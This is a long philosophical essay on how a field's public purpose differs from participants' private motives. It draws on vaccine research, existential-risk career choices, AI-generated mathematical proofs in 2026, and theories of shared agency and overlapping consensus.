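# A Field's Purpose and a Participant's Private Aims: When It Is Ethical to Work in a Field for Other Reasons

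## The distinction between a field's purpose and a participant's aims

People often take up a field of work for reasons that have little to do with the field's purpose. Vaccine research exists to prevent disease, but one researcher may hope to grow rich from a patent, another may want a prize, and another may want her country to develop a vaccine before its rivals do. This last researcher can honestly say both that she does the work for national prestige and that the work is meant to keep people from falling ill, because the first is a fact about her and the second is a fact about vaccine research. In practice, a researcher's aims and the field's purpose can still lead to different choices, and then it matters whether the difference harms the work or misleads the people who rely on it.

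The distinction appears in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates asks whether the physician, strictly speaking, heals the sick or makes money. Thrasymachus concedes that the physician is a healer. Socrates explains the fee by arguing that each art produces its own good, as medicine produces health and navigation produces safety at sea, while pay comes from a separate "art of pay" that the physician also practises. He points out that a pilot may grow healthier at sea, but this does not make navigation a branch of medicine. A physician who treats someone for free still does the patient good, so the good cannot consist in the fee.

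Thrasymachus raises a strong objection with the example of a shepherd. The shepherd tends and fattens sheep so that they can be eaten or sold, though an onlooker might think he does it for their welfare. Socrates replies that the shepherd *as a shepherd* attends only to the good of the flock, and that anyone who eats or sells it acts in another capacity. This reply is hard to refute mainly because Socrates has made it true by definition. Thrasymachus seems to be right about actual sheep farming. The distinction between purpose and private gain still holds despite his objection, but one cannot infer a field's purpose from the kindest description of its daily work.

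A *field* is a continuing body of work with shared problems, standards and institutions, such as medicine, palaeontology or mathematics. In *Discoveries and The Emergence of New Fields in Science*, the philosopher of science Lindley Darden (1978) defined scientific fields more narrowly. On that definition, a field has a central problem, a domain of items that its members take to be facts bearing on the problem, expectations about how to solve it, techniques, and the concepts, laws and theories that members try out as solutions. The definition doesn't include members' reasons for joining, so one could describe all of genetics in Darden's terms without knowing why anyone became a geneticist. It also leaves out hospitals, licensing boards and funders, so medicine and policy work need the wider definition.

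A field's *collective purpose* is what it publicly exists to achieve, and what justifies its standards and its claim on public support. Vaccine research also produces patents and doctoral theses, but its purpose is to prevent disease, and that purpose is what justifies the risks of clinical trials. A *private aim* is what a particular participant wants to bring about by working in the field. It is private only in the sense that it belongs to the participant, and it may be selfish or altruistic, secret or openly stated. A *background motive* is the reason a person puts effort into the field at all. Motive and aim are often the same, as when someone works for fame, but they can differ. Someone whose sister died of measles may be motivated by grief and aim to rid their country of the disease.

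Everyone in a field has some background motive, including the people whom colleagues admire for their purity. In *Principles of Research*, an address for the physicist Max Planck's sixtieth birthday, Einstein (1918) imagined an angel driving out of the temple of science everyone who had come for ambition, the pleasure of exercising a superior intellect, or purely practical ends. He admitted that many of them had built much, perhaps most, of the temple. But he was sure that such people alone would never have built it, since they would have been as content to become engineers, officers or tradesmen. He gave no evidence for this, and it would be hard to test, but it suggests that a motive may be harmless in one participant and ruinous if everyone has it. The people the angel spared also had personal reasons that were distinct from the purpose of physics. Einstein thought they wanted to escape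 the dreariness of everyday life and find peace in a simplified picture of the world.

### Five things that a single question can run together

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), drew a finer set of distinctions in March 2026. He was writing in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026) explains how to argue in public for reprogenetics, technology that lets parents influence which genes a future child receives, while working on it because of the danger from AI. The five-part scheme fits the researcher who wants national prestige equally well.

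| Part | What it covers | The vaccine researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Background motive | Why she devotes so much effort to the field | She wants her country to produce the first vaccine against a new virus |
| Explanation of the motive | How she describes and justifies that motive to other people | She tells an interviewer that she wants her country to be first |
| Working aims | The concrete results she pursues inside the field | A vaccine that prevents deaths and keeps for six months in an ordinary refrigerator |
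| Explanation of the working aims | How she describes and justifies those results, and what she commits herself to | She publishes a trial plan that fixes in advance which result will count as success |
| Public case | The reasons she offers society for developing and using the vaccine | The vaccine will save lives and relieve hospitals, whichever country makes it |

Benson-Tilsen's own phrases for the working aims and the public case were "concrete aims" and "proposed societal motivation".

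Each part can change while the rest stay the same. If the researcher tells the interviewer that she thinks only of the patients, she misstates her motive, but everything in her trial plan is still true. If she is frank about prestige but runs the trial to measure something other than what she told the volunteers, she is dishonest about the work. A critic who says only that she "has a hidden agenda" has not said which of these she did, and they call for different remedies.

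Benson-Tilsen also set conditions on how the parts should fit together. The explanations of the motive and the aims should be truthful, open and clear. The working aims should agree with the public case and have clear boundaries, so that a person can make commitments based on them. The scheme is permissive because no condition requires the background motive to agree with the public case. The vaccine researcher may care very little about foreign patients, provided that her laboratory work is the work the public case describes.

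Benson-Tilsen took this trouble for both intellectual and social reasons. Arguing that a technology is good "on its own terms", even for people who reject the background motive, means defending a stronger position and giving critics more to attack. The vaccine researcher would likewise have to show someone indifferent to her country's standing that the vaccine is worth having. The social reason was that people who do not share the motive still have to coordinate on how to use the technology, and Benson-Tilsen expected them to do so around the working aims and the public case.

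Elsewhere in *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen called for a "motivational firewall" between background motive and concrete aims, which keeps the motive from setting or justifying the aims. If the public case for the vaccine was that it would prevent deaths, the researcher would breach the firewall by measuring protection against mild fever because that trial would finish sooner and let her country be first. The firewall must allow the motive some influence, since it brought her to vaccines. A workable reading is that prestige stops counting as a reason once she is deciding what to make and how to test it, and that she never uses it to persuade volunteers to enrol.

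### Four relations between a private aim and the purpose

To predict whether a person's aim will damage the work, it helps to ask what has to happen to the field's purpose for them to get what they want. Whether the aim is selfish or altruistic is a poor guide. The answers fall into four broad groups. This grouping is the report's own and does not come from Benson-Tilsen or anyone else named here.

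A person can achieve some aims only if the field achieves its purpose. For example, a researcher may want to protect her father, whose immune system is too weak for vaccination, by developing a vaccine that stops the people around him from infecting him. A vaccine that does not work would not protect him, so she has good reason to want an honest trial.

A person can also pursue other aims alongside the field's purpose, through the same work but for a separate result. A researcher might use a vaccine project to train young scientists from her home region. Either the vaccine or the training could succeed without the other, or both could succeed. But the training takes hours and places on the team that could otherwise go to the vaccine.

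Some aims also do not depend on the field's purpose. The clearest example is a salary that is paid every month whatever the trial finds. It gives the researcher no reason to harm the work, but also no reason to do it better than she must to keep her job.

Finally, a participant's aim may require the field's purpose to fail. For example, a vaccine researcher who has bet on a fall in her company's share price needs its vaccine to fail.

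One word can cover several kinds of aim. "Money", for example, can mean a salary or the profit from a bet against the company's shares. With fame, the different aims are harder to tell apart. A researcher who wants to be the person who stopped an epidemic needs a vaccine that works, but if she only wants people to believe she stopped it, convincing results are enough, and her aim no longer depends on the field's purpose. Other people could not tell which she wanted until the data came in badly. Good intentions do not guarantee that an aim fits the purpose either. A physicist who joins a weapons programme to make sure the bomb never works may have a more altruistic aim than anyone else there, but it requires the programme to fail.

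### Existential risk as a reason to enter other fields

One altruistic motive, the wish to reduce existential risk, now brings people into an unusually wide range of fields. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar definition in *Existential Risks* (2002) and later sorted the possible catastrophes into four classes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Humanity may die out early. It may survive but never reach technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. It may reach maturity in a form that is bad beyond repair, or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them.

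Existential catastrophes other than extinction matter because people could survive and still lose nearly everything. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, mentions a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. The exact definition is disputed. If an event counts only when it in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, people living just after such a takeover could not be certain that a catastrophe had happened, since the regime might yet fall. A definition based on *expected* value would let them judge by the evidence they had. Greaves adds that philosophers disagree about whether early extinction would be enormously bad, because the answer depends on contested questions such as how to value lives that never begin. So a person motivated by reducing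 existential risk cannot assume that colleagues or the public will share that motive, even if they accept all the facts.

Such people work in fields founded for other ends because the risk they want to reduce may come from those fields. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred. Bostrom attributed most of the risk to human activity, and the largest dangers to possible breakthroughs in areas such as biotechnology and machine intelligence. The people who work on these technologies mostly do so to cure diseases, make money, defend a country or make discoveries. Anyone who wants to make the technology safer has to influence those people, and one way is to join them.

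Because the supposed stakes are so large, even slight influence can look worth a career. Bostrom's most conservative calculation assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which gives at least $10^{16}$ lives of normal length. Lowering the chance of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, would then save $10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$ (a hundred million) lives in expectation. Bostrom states the simplifying assumptions behind this result, including that value adds up across lives and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Bostrom also treats the resulting priority as a rule of thumb and grants that there are other moral ends.

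Vaccine research has drawn people and money for reasons beyond a vaccine's immediate purpose. *Announcing Alvea* (Fish, 2022) introduced an "EA COVID vaccine project", where EA stands for effective altruism, and based its case on access and speed. In some countries fewer than 10% of people had received a dose, and drug companies had only just started testing shots against the Omicron variant. Three months later the funder Open Philanthropy awarded the company $5 million. Its public grant record, *Alvea*, lists the grant under biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, part of its work on global catastrophic risks. If that category reflects the funder's aim, it wanted to prepare for a far worse pandemic, which is distinct from supplying vaccines to people who lack them but compatible with it. Even a disappointing vaccine could serve that aim by leaving behind a faster way to make the next one.

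Career advisers now recommend fields well beyond biology. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, lists journalism, AI hardware, nuclear weapons safety and US electoral politics among its top paths. Its guide *AI safety in national security* argues for entering that field because government spending shapes what AI companies build and few people inside know the full range of risks from advanced AI. The guide also warns of a serious risk of contributing to harm. 80,000 Hours tells readers considering these government jobs that they will need to be comfortable serving US interests specifically, and that they may have no colleagues whose main motive is AI safety.

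## What makes something the purpose of a field

Nobody founded mathematics, so unlike a hospital, it has no founding documents that state its aims. The people who practise it, pay for it and use it can disagree about what it is for, and until they know, they can't tell whether someone's private aim fits that purpose. Philosophers have mostly looked for a purpose in what participants strive for. The sociologist Robert Merton and the management consultant Stafford Beer looked at what an activity brings about, which may be something nobody intended.

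### What participants strive for

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagined teaching chess to an intelligent seven-year-old who has no interest in the game but wants sweets. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and plays just badly enough that the child can win with effort. The sweets give the child a reason to play and to try hard, but while they are the only reason, the child also has every reason to cheat whenever it would work. MacIntyre hoped that the child would come to value what chess itself offers, such as its particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. The child would then have a reason not to cheat, because cheating doesn't provide those things.

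MacIntyre called the sweets an *external good*, because the child could also have earned them by washing dishes. A chess player's kind of strategic imagination is an *internal good*, which people can get only by playing chess or a similar game. MacIntyre thought that only people with experience of the game could judge it. External goods are also typically someone's property, so one person having more leaves less for others, whereas a brilliant new opening benefits everyone who plays. He used the word *practice* for a complex cooperative activity with internal goods and its own standards of excellence, such as chess, physics or medicine, but not noughts and crosses. Practices need institutions such as clubs, laboratories and hospitals, but these have to concern themselves with money and status, which always puts the practice at some risk.

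The example explains well why a participant's reasons can matter to the work, but it is less helpful for finding a field's purpose. A parent who has never seen a laboratory can tell whether children have stopped dying of measles, and would be just as glad if something other than a vaccine had prevented the deaths. So preventing disease looks like an external good by MacIntyre's test, even though it is the purpose of vaccine research. A defender of the test could answer that the internal good is preventing disease *by excellent vaccine research*. That may be what the best researchers love about their work, but it isn't why anyone volunteers for a trial.

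The philosopher Seumas Miller (2009) holds that all social institutions exist to realise collective ends, and indeed to produce collective goods. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Social Institutions*, defines a collective end as one that each participant has but none can realise alone. In a battle, for example, mortar crews destroy the enemy's guns, pilots cover the advance and infantry take the ground, all to defeat the enemy. People may hold such an end without putting it into words.

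Miller's account has difficulty with people who work only for their wages. If every nurse and cleaner in a hospital cared only about being paid, it is unclear in what sense they would share the end of healing patients. Miller's entry lists this objection without answering it there, but its claim that an end can be implicit in behaviour is a partial reply. Staff who sterilise the instruments and hurry when a patient gets worse behave as people who aimed to heal patients would. The shared end can also be minimal. In Miller's example of an election, voters want different candidates to win, but all genuine voters share the end that whoever gets the most votes takes office.

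Miller also explains that a purpose binds people largely because of the good the institution provides and the needs and rights of the people it serves. Sharing an end does not create duties by itself, since burglars share ends too. A police officer has a duty to arrest an offender partly because the victim has a right to protection, regardless of what the officer cares about.

### What the activity brings about

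In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949), Merton discussed practices that survive even though they fail to do what participants want. His best-known example was the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people. Merton suggested that the ceremonies strengthen the group by regularly bringing its scattered members together, even though they do not bring rain and outsiders may dismiss them as superstition. In his terms, a *manifest function* is a useful consequence that participants intend and recognise, and a *latent function* is one that they neither intend nor recognise.

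The dancers perform the ceremonies to bring rain, so solidarity is not the real purpose. Even if an anthropologist showed that a shared feast would unite the group better, the dancers would have no reason to switch. A latent function may explain why a practice lasts, but it can't guide participants until they notice it. They can then adopt it as a purpose, as a village does when it keeps a tiny school open because the school holds the village together.

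Beer went further than Merton and left intentions out altogether. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) he wrote that the purpose of a system is what it does, and that there is no point in claiming that it exists to do what it "constantly fails to do". His home in west Wales was forty miles from a mainline railway station, and the small connecting train was noisy and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that the purpose of the railway was to discourage him from travelling by rail. Beer knew that such examples might seem absurd, but he used them to argue that observers attribute purposes to a system, and that a passenger may attribute a different purpose than the management does.

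The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attacked the slogan in April 2025 on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients has the purpose of curing as many as it can, and cures only two-thirds because cancer is hard to cure. New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, but this is a side effect of moving people, which is their purpose. Many readers defended a milder version of Beer's idea, which Alexander discussed in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. They argued that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agreed that this is worth considering, but objected that the slogan treats it as the only possible explanation. Iran's intelligence agency, he pointed out, keeps failing to stop Israeli infiltration, yet anyone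 who assumes that stopping it is the agency's purpose will predict what the agency does next far better than someone who doesn't, because they will expect it to question security staff and look for spies.

Alexander seems right about hospitals and spy agencies, and his point about prediction suggests a useful test: we can identify a purpose by what people count as failure and what they do about it. Doctors who lose a third of their patients look for better treatments, but a bus company whose emissions fell wouldn't try to raise them again.

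The reply works less well for fields. Alexander treats "purpose" as a synonym for "goal", and one can ask a hospital's trustees about their goals. A reader cited the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that a system's behaviour reveals its purpose better than its stated goals do. Alexander granted that this makes sense for undesigned systems with no humans in them. A field is largely undesigned, but it has many humans in it. If everyone in a field praises clear explanation but hiring committees only count papers, an outsider has good evidence about what people in the field will produce. Calling this a fact about the field's incentives is probably clearer than calling paper-counting its purpose, but Beer was right that stated aims don't settle what the purpose is.

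### Revising a purpose, and refusing one

The most defensible view combines parts of these accounts. A field's purpose is a good that participants publicly work towards and judge their failures by, and that gives outsiders a reason to support them. How a community should choose such a purpose is a separate question about how people who want different things can cooperate.

Participants can, and often should, revise a field's purpose. MacIntyre held that the goals of a practice such as painting or physics are not fixed for all time but change through its history. Miller's entry makes a similar point about organisations. No set of rules and ends covers every contingency, so it is desirable to let people in certain roles adjust old ends and sometimes work out new ones. But people outside the field also have a stake in its purpose. Vaccine researchers could extend their field from preventing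 infections to treating cancer, and most of the public would probably still see good reason to support it. They could not rightly decide among themselves that the field exists to make elegant molecules and then keep recruiting volunteers with the old justification. A rich newcomer also cannot revise a field's purpose simply by acting on a different one, although enough money can change what the field does in practice.

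A field can have several purposes. Universities both discover knowledge and pass it on. Medicine cures disease and relieves suffering, and a doctor treating a dying patient may have to choose between another round of treatment and a comfortable last month. People in the field then need some view about which purpose comes first and when. Having several purposes also makes it easier for someone with an outside aim to find one that fits it after the fact.

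Some purposes are bad. A secret police force could develop a field of research on breaking prisoners. MacIntyre allowed that some practices might be evil, though he doubted that any were and did not think that torture qualified as a practice. On Miller's view, the shared end of breaking prisoners creates no duty to do it well, because there is no good to ground the duty. Participants still have duties from other sources, such as the duty not to injure a laboratory technician. A purpose can give people reason to do their work well even without official approval. Miller describes a skilled surgeon who transplants hearts in a country where transplants are illegal. The patients' need for the hearts is still a reason to operate well.

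### Mathematics after the autumn of 2026

Mathematics is a hard case because a theorem is true whether or not anyone understands it. If the purpose of mathematics is to establish truths, any correct proof serves it, even one that no human can follow. The topologist and Fields medallist William Thurston argued instead, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), that mathematicians produce human understanding and succeed when people can think about mathematics more clearly and effectively. As evidence, he cited the reception of the four-colour theorem, the theorem that any flat map needs at most four colours to keep neighbouring regions distinct. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness and arose because mathematicians still wanted a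 proof they could understand.

Thurston also drew a lesson from his own early career, when he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years people were leaving the subject, and mathematicians were advising one another to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He blamed papers that newcomers found forbidding and the lack of credit left for others to earn, rather than a shortage of interesting questions. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into sharing the background that others needed. Correct proofs can drive mathematicians out of a subject if they come too fast and with too little explanation.

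OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September 2026, that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October it published hundreds of manuscripts. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems. OpenAI classed 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten problems.

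OpenAI gave more than one reason for the work. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it said it hoped to push forward "the frontier of human knowledge" and promised to fund workshops on understanding the major results. It also said it was important to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences to build better tools for those fields. An advisory group of nine mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whom OpenAI had consulted, had already published recommendations. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (Сизов, 2026), the first was that AI companies stop testing their own models on hard mathematical problems.

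On 26 October OpenAI announced three more discoveries and changed how it released them. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". To turn the data into understanding, OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study the results. This concedes a good deal to Thurston, since the company no longer presents a correct proof as the finished product. It is still disputed whether one party can supply the proofs and leave the understanding to another.

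There is a reasonable case that it can. A survey telescope produces far more images than its builders could interpret, and astronomers elsewhere use those images to make discoveries. Knowing that a statement is true and having a proof to study is also a much better starting point than having neither. Funders have begun to support this kind of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, which funds basic science, committed $15 million in funding and resources for mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research.

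In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Tarik Aougab (2026) rejects the idea that the purpose of mathematics is to produce truths. Aougab imagines a society that divides its resources for mathematics according to each recipient's capacity to produce mathematical truth, whether the recipient is a human, a computer model or a plank of wood. Humans might then receive very little. Aougab concludes that the premise is wrong, because mathematics is "by definition a human practice". Like Socrates's definition of the shepherd, this definition assumes the answer, and a company could use another word for what its models do. Aougab's stronger argument is that humans cannot achieve *any* purpose of mathematics unless they have the time and opportunity to study it.

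Mathematicians emphasised understanding long before AI's recent success at proving theorems. Thurston wrote in 1994, and the four-colour dispute is older still. A sceptic might still find the emphasis convenient. The stronger version of that charge concerns incentives, and some mathematicians make it themselves. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, describe an "ownership culture" built around publication records and being first to a result. They want departments to rely more on talks, oral examinations and collaborative work when they hire and train people, and they think the central task is to preserve and expand humanity's capacity to understand mathematics. If they are right, mathematicians had been rewarding one another for something only loosely connected to the purpose they professed, and AI has made the gap hard to ignore.

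An earlier episode shows how a correct result can still disappoint the people working on it. A mostly early-career team had spent almost two years preparing a computer-checked proof of a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. A company then used its AI system, Gauss, to finish the proof. The mathematician Matt Ballard called this "drive-by proving". Humans had already proved the theorem, so the added certainty was worth relatively little, and much of the project's value lay in what the team would learn and build by doing the work.

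The best evidence about early-career mathematicians comes from a survey by three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff's *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). It began as a questionnaire for their own department, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), and spread to nearly 60 institutions. In the end 268 graduate students and postdocs answered. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives the main results:

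| Question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | about 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenured post | 76% expect it to be harder | 7% expect it to be easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Eighty-six respondents would be "very unhappy" if an AI solved a problem they were working on, and 6 would be "very happy". Many use AI tools anyway. DeepTech reports that about 17% of respondents pay $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription, and attributes the spending mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

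These figures are limited evidence about the October releases, because almost everyone answered before 6 October and was reacting to the preceding months. People who were worried may have been more likely to respond, and those who said they intended to leave may not do so. The answers also mix different kinds of loss. Someone who is unhappy that an AI solved their problem may miss the pleasure of working it out, which is one of MacIntyre's internal goods, or the credit and the job that would have followed. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, an essay from Washington University in St. Louis, distinguishes the threat to mathematicians' careers from the threat to the function of mathematics, and notes that either could occur without the other.

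If the purpose is understanding, though, the two threats are connected, because only people who have studied mathematics for years can understand a hard proof. A car factory can cut jobs without making fewer cars, but if mathematics loses most of its graduate students, there will be fewer people for OpenAI's shepherds to organise. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much work they may have. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, wrote it in about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community confirmed that it was correct, but DeepTech noted that people had not yet had time to understand how it works.

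Whether the releases served mathematics therefore depends on which purpose one has in mind. They served the search for truth immediately and on an extraordinary scale, but they have served understanding only where people have since worked through the proofs, and they may have harmed it by discouraging the people who would do that work. A company that wants to test a model or show what it can do needs correct proofs, but it doesn't need anyone to understand them. Any help it gives with understanding must therefore come from another motive or from pressure by mathematicians.

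## How people with different reasons can share one purpose

A company that wants to test its model and a mathematician who wants to understand a theorem can work on the same proof, but it is less clear whether they can share a purpose. Few fields could exist if acting together required people to have the same reasons, since colleagues in a hospital or a laboratory rarely want exactly the same things. Philosophers of action have worked out in some detail how much people must agree on to act together, mostly using everyday examples such as painting a house.

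### Painting a house together

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2022) starts with one person's intentions, which he treats as parts of plans. Planning to do something brings requirements that wishing doesn't. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month has to work out how to get there, and she has to rule out being in Paris at the same time. If she only wished to visit, she wouldn't have to do either, because people can wish to be in two cities at once.

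Bratman then builds a shared intention out of five conditions on individual plans. Suppose Ruth and Tom own a shabby house and share an intention to paint it.

1. Each intends that *the two of them* paint the house. This is more than intending to do some painting and expecting that the other will too.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. A gangster who means to drive someone to San Francisco in the boot of his car can say that they are going there together, but he doesn't need his passenger to intend it.
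3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they adjust to each other as they go. If Ruth wants grey walls and Tom wants yellow ones, they have to settle it, and Ruth can't secretly refill Tom's tin.
4. Other things being equal, each keeps the intention for as long as the other does, and no longer. Perhaps painting alone is no fun, or neither could manage the house alone, or they have promised each other.
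5. All of this is out in the open between them.

The first condition explains much of the coordination between Ruth and Tom. Ruth's plan includes Tom's painting as well as her own, so if he can't reach the gutters, she has the same kind of reason to hold his ladder as she has to buy herself a brush. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) allows that she might find any help too burdensome, but treats this as an unusual case. He explains coordination by the ordinary consistency of each person's plans, without supposing that the pair has a mind of its own. He claims only that conditions like these are enough for people to share an intention, and leaves open whether they could share one in other ways.

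None of the five conditions mentions why anyone wants to paint the house. In Bratman's (2014) lecture slides, one painter can't stand the colour and the other can't stand the mildew. Even the openness requirement covers only their intentions, though they may owe each other an explanation of their reasons on other grounds.

Their reasons still affect the work. Tom, who hates the mildew, will want to spend the money on a fungicidal primer, while Ruth will want to spend Saturday comparing shades. The third condition commits them to bargaining until their plans fit, but they never have to agree about what was wrong with the house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes legislators from rival parties who pass a law together although each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable. There is probably some limit to which reasons are compatible with sharing an activity.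 If Tom joined in only to get more control over Ruth, it would be doubtful that they were sharing it.

### Workers who do not care about the result

Bratman designed his account for duets and quartets rather than orchestras with conductors. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro thinks it fails for almost every large organisation. In *Massively Shared Agency*, Shapiro (2011) imagines that Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he tells them. Baker scrapes the old paint off Abel's house, and Charlie follows with a fresh coat. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker replies that it makes no difference, because he will get his money anyway. Baker intends to scrape, but he can't have intended that the two of them paint the house. If he had, he would now pick up a brush, tell Abel or try to persuade Charlie to stay. Yet Shapiro thinks that if Charlie changes his mind and finishes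 the job, the two men will have intentionally painted the house together.

Shapiro therefore replaces the shared intention with a shared *plan*, which people can carry out together even if none of them wants the result. Someone designs the plan, at least partly for the members of a group, so that they can do something together by following it. The members accept the plan, which means that each does his own part and lets the others do theirs. They settle conflicts peacefully and openly, all of this is common knowledge, and the work gets done because people follow the plan. In a large group, only most members need to accept the plan, and they needn't know its contents as long as they can find out the parts that concern them.

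One could object that Abel simply hired two men who weren't doing anything together. Intuitions differ here, and Butterfill (2025) argues that rival accounts of shared intention may each be right about different phenomena. For a field, whether the work counts as shared matters less than what an indifferent participant does when a problem comes up that the plan doesn't cover. If Ruth found rot under the paint, she would tell Tom, whereas Baker would scrape around it unless Abel had mentioned rot.

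Shapiro accepts this drawback. Alienated workers will probably need detailed guidance, and often someone with authority to check on them, before they act as committed workers would. Such guidance is feasible for scraping paint but not for research, where people constantly run into things no one planned for. So a field can employ many indifferent people in jobs that others can specify and check. For work that calls for judgement, the field needs people who care about its purpose or about something that depends on achieving it. The terms of payment can create this dependence. If Abel paid only for a finished house, Baker would have good reason to stop Charlie from leaving, even if Baker hated Abel.

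### A museum that ran on different aims

The Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, relied on people with little in common. Star and Griesemer studied its first three decades in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989). Annie Alexander, the heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its director.

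| Participant | What they wanted | What they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Grinnell | Evidence for a theory of how changing environments drive natural selection | Research plans and rules for collecting |
| Alexander | A record of California's wildlife before development destroyed it | Money, daily oversight and more than 20,000 specimens |
| Amateur naturalists | Time outdoors, and a role in science and conservation | Specimens and field notes |
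| Trappers | Mostly money | Animals that were rare or hard to catch |
| The university | Prestige and outside funding | A home for the museum |

To test his ideas, Grinnell needed specimens and a record of exactly where and when each animal had lived and which other species lived around it. He and his staff therefore wrote precise rules for preserving specimens, labelling them and taking notes on their habitats. Amateurs could follow the rules without knowing or believing any evolutionary theory, because the rules covered only how to collect, not why. The rules also had to be undemanding enough not to spoil a camping trip. Trappers were harder to win over. Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to persuade one to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull, and that the extra care in skinning annoyed them.

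Star and Griesemer called the specimens, field notes and maps *boundary objects*, meaning things that several groups can each adapt to their own needs but that remain recognisably the same for all of them. Star and Griesemer distinguished four types. The first is a repository, such as the museum's collection, which people can draw on without first negotiating what it is for. The second is an ideal type, such as the concept of a species, which describes no single animal exactly but lets everyone communicate. The third is an object with coincident boundaries, which has the same outline for every group but different contents. Amateurs filled the map of California with trails and campsites, while biologists filled it with ecological "life zones". The fourth is a standardised form, such as the one collectors filled in when they caught an animal.

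After the term became popular, Star complained in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* that many people who used it focused on the flexibility and neglected the rest. A slogan that everyone can read in their own way is flexible too, but Grinnell's labels were useful because they also fixed some facts that nobody could reinterpret, such as the place and the date.

The museum's participants did agree to some extent. Many wanted to preserve California's nature, and those who didn't, including the trappers, dealt with the museum through money. Star and Griesemer admit that they could tell the director's and the patron's stories much more fully than the collectors', so the trappers may have thought worse of the arrangement than Alexander's letters suggest.

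### Choosing a purpose that others can support

People with different reasons can also cooperate on terrible things. Bratman's conditions could fit two torturers, and Shapiro's could fit a gang of bank robbers. Political philosophers study how citizens who disagree about religion and morality can live under one constitution, and looking at that problem helps in choosing a purpose that deserves cooperation.

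John Rawls thought that free societies would always contain such disagreement. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, he hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with opposing doctrines affirm the same conception of justice, each for reasons from their own doctrine. A Christian might support religious freedom because God does not value forced faith, and an atheist because people should run their own lives. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that rests on interests alone and lasts only while circumstances favour it. His example was sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants, who tolerated each other only while neither was strong enough to suppress the other.

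In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls says philosophers should first work out principles without tailoring them to what a dominant group wants or presupposing any one religious or philosophical doctrine. Only then should they see which doctrines can support those principles. He was answering some critics who suspected that he was merely looking for a deal that powerful groups would accept. People in a field can likewise state a purpose without relying on any participant's private premises, and then find out who has reason to support it.

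The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubted that people usually need to agree on principles. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he pointed out that judges who disagree about the theory behind a law often agree on how to decide a case. Ordinary people can likewise agree to protect endangered species even if one thinks humans have duties to nature, another worries about ecological stability and a third hopes for new medicines. Sunstein thought that keeping quiet about deeper reasons was often a way of showing respect. He also recognised that people can agree and all be wrong, and that they may need more theory to find out.

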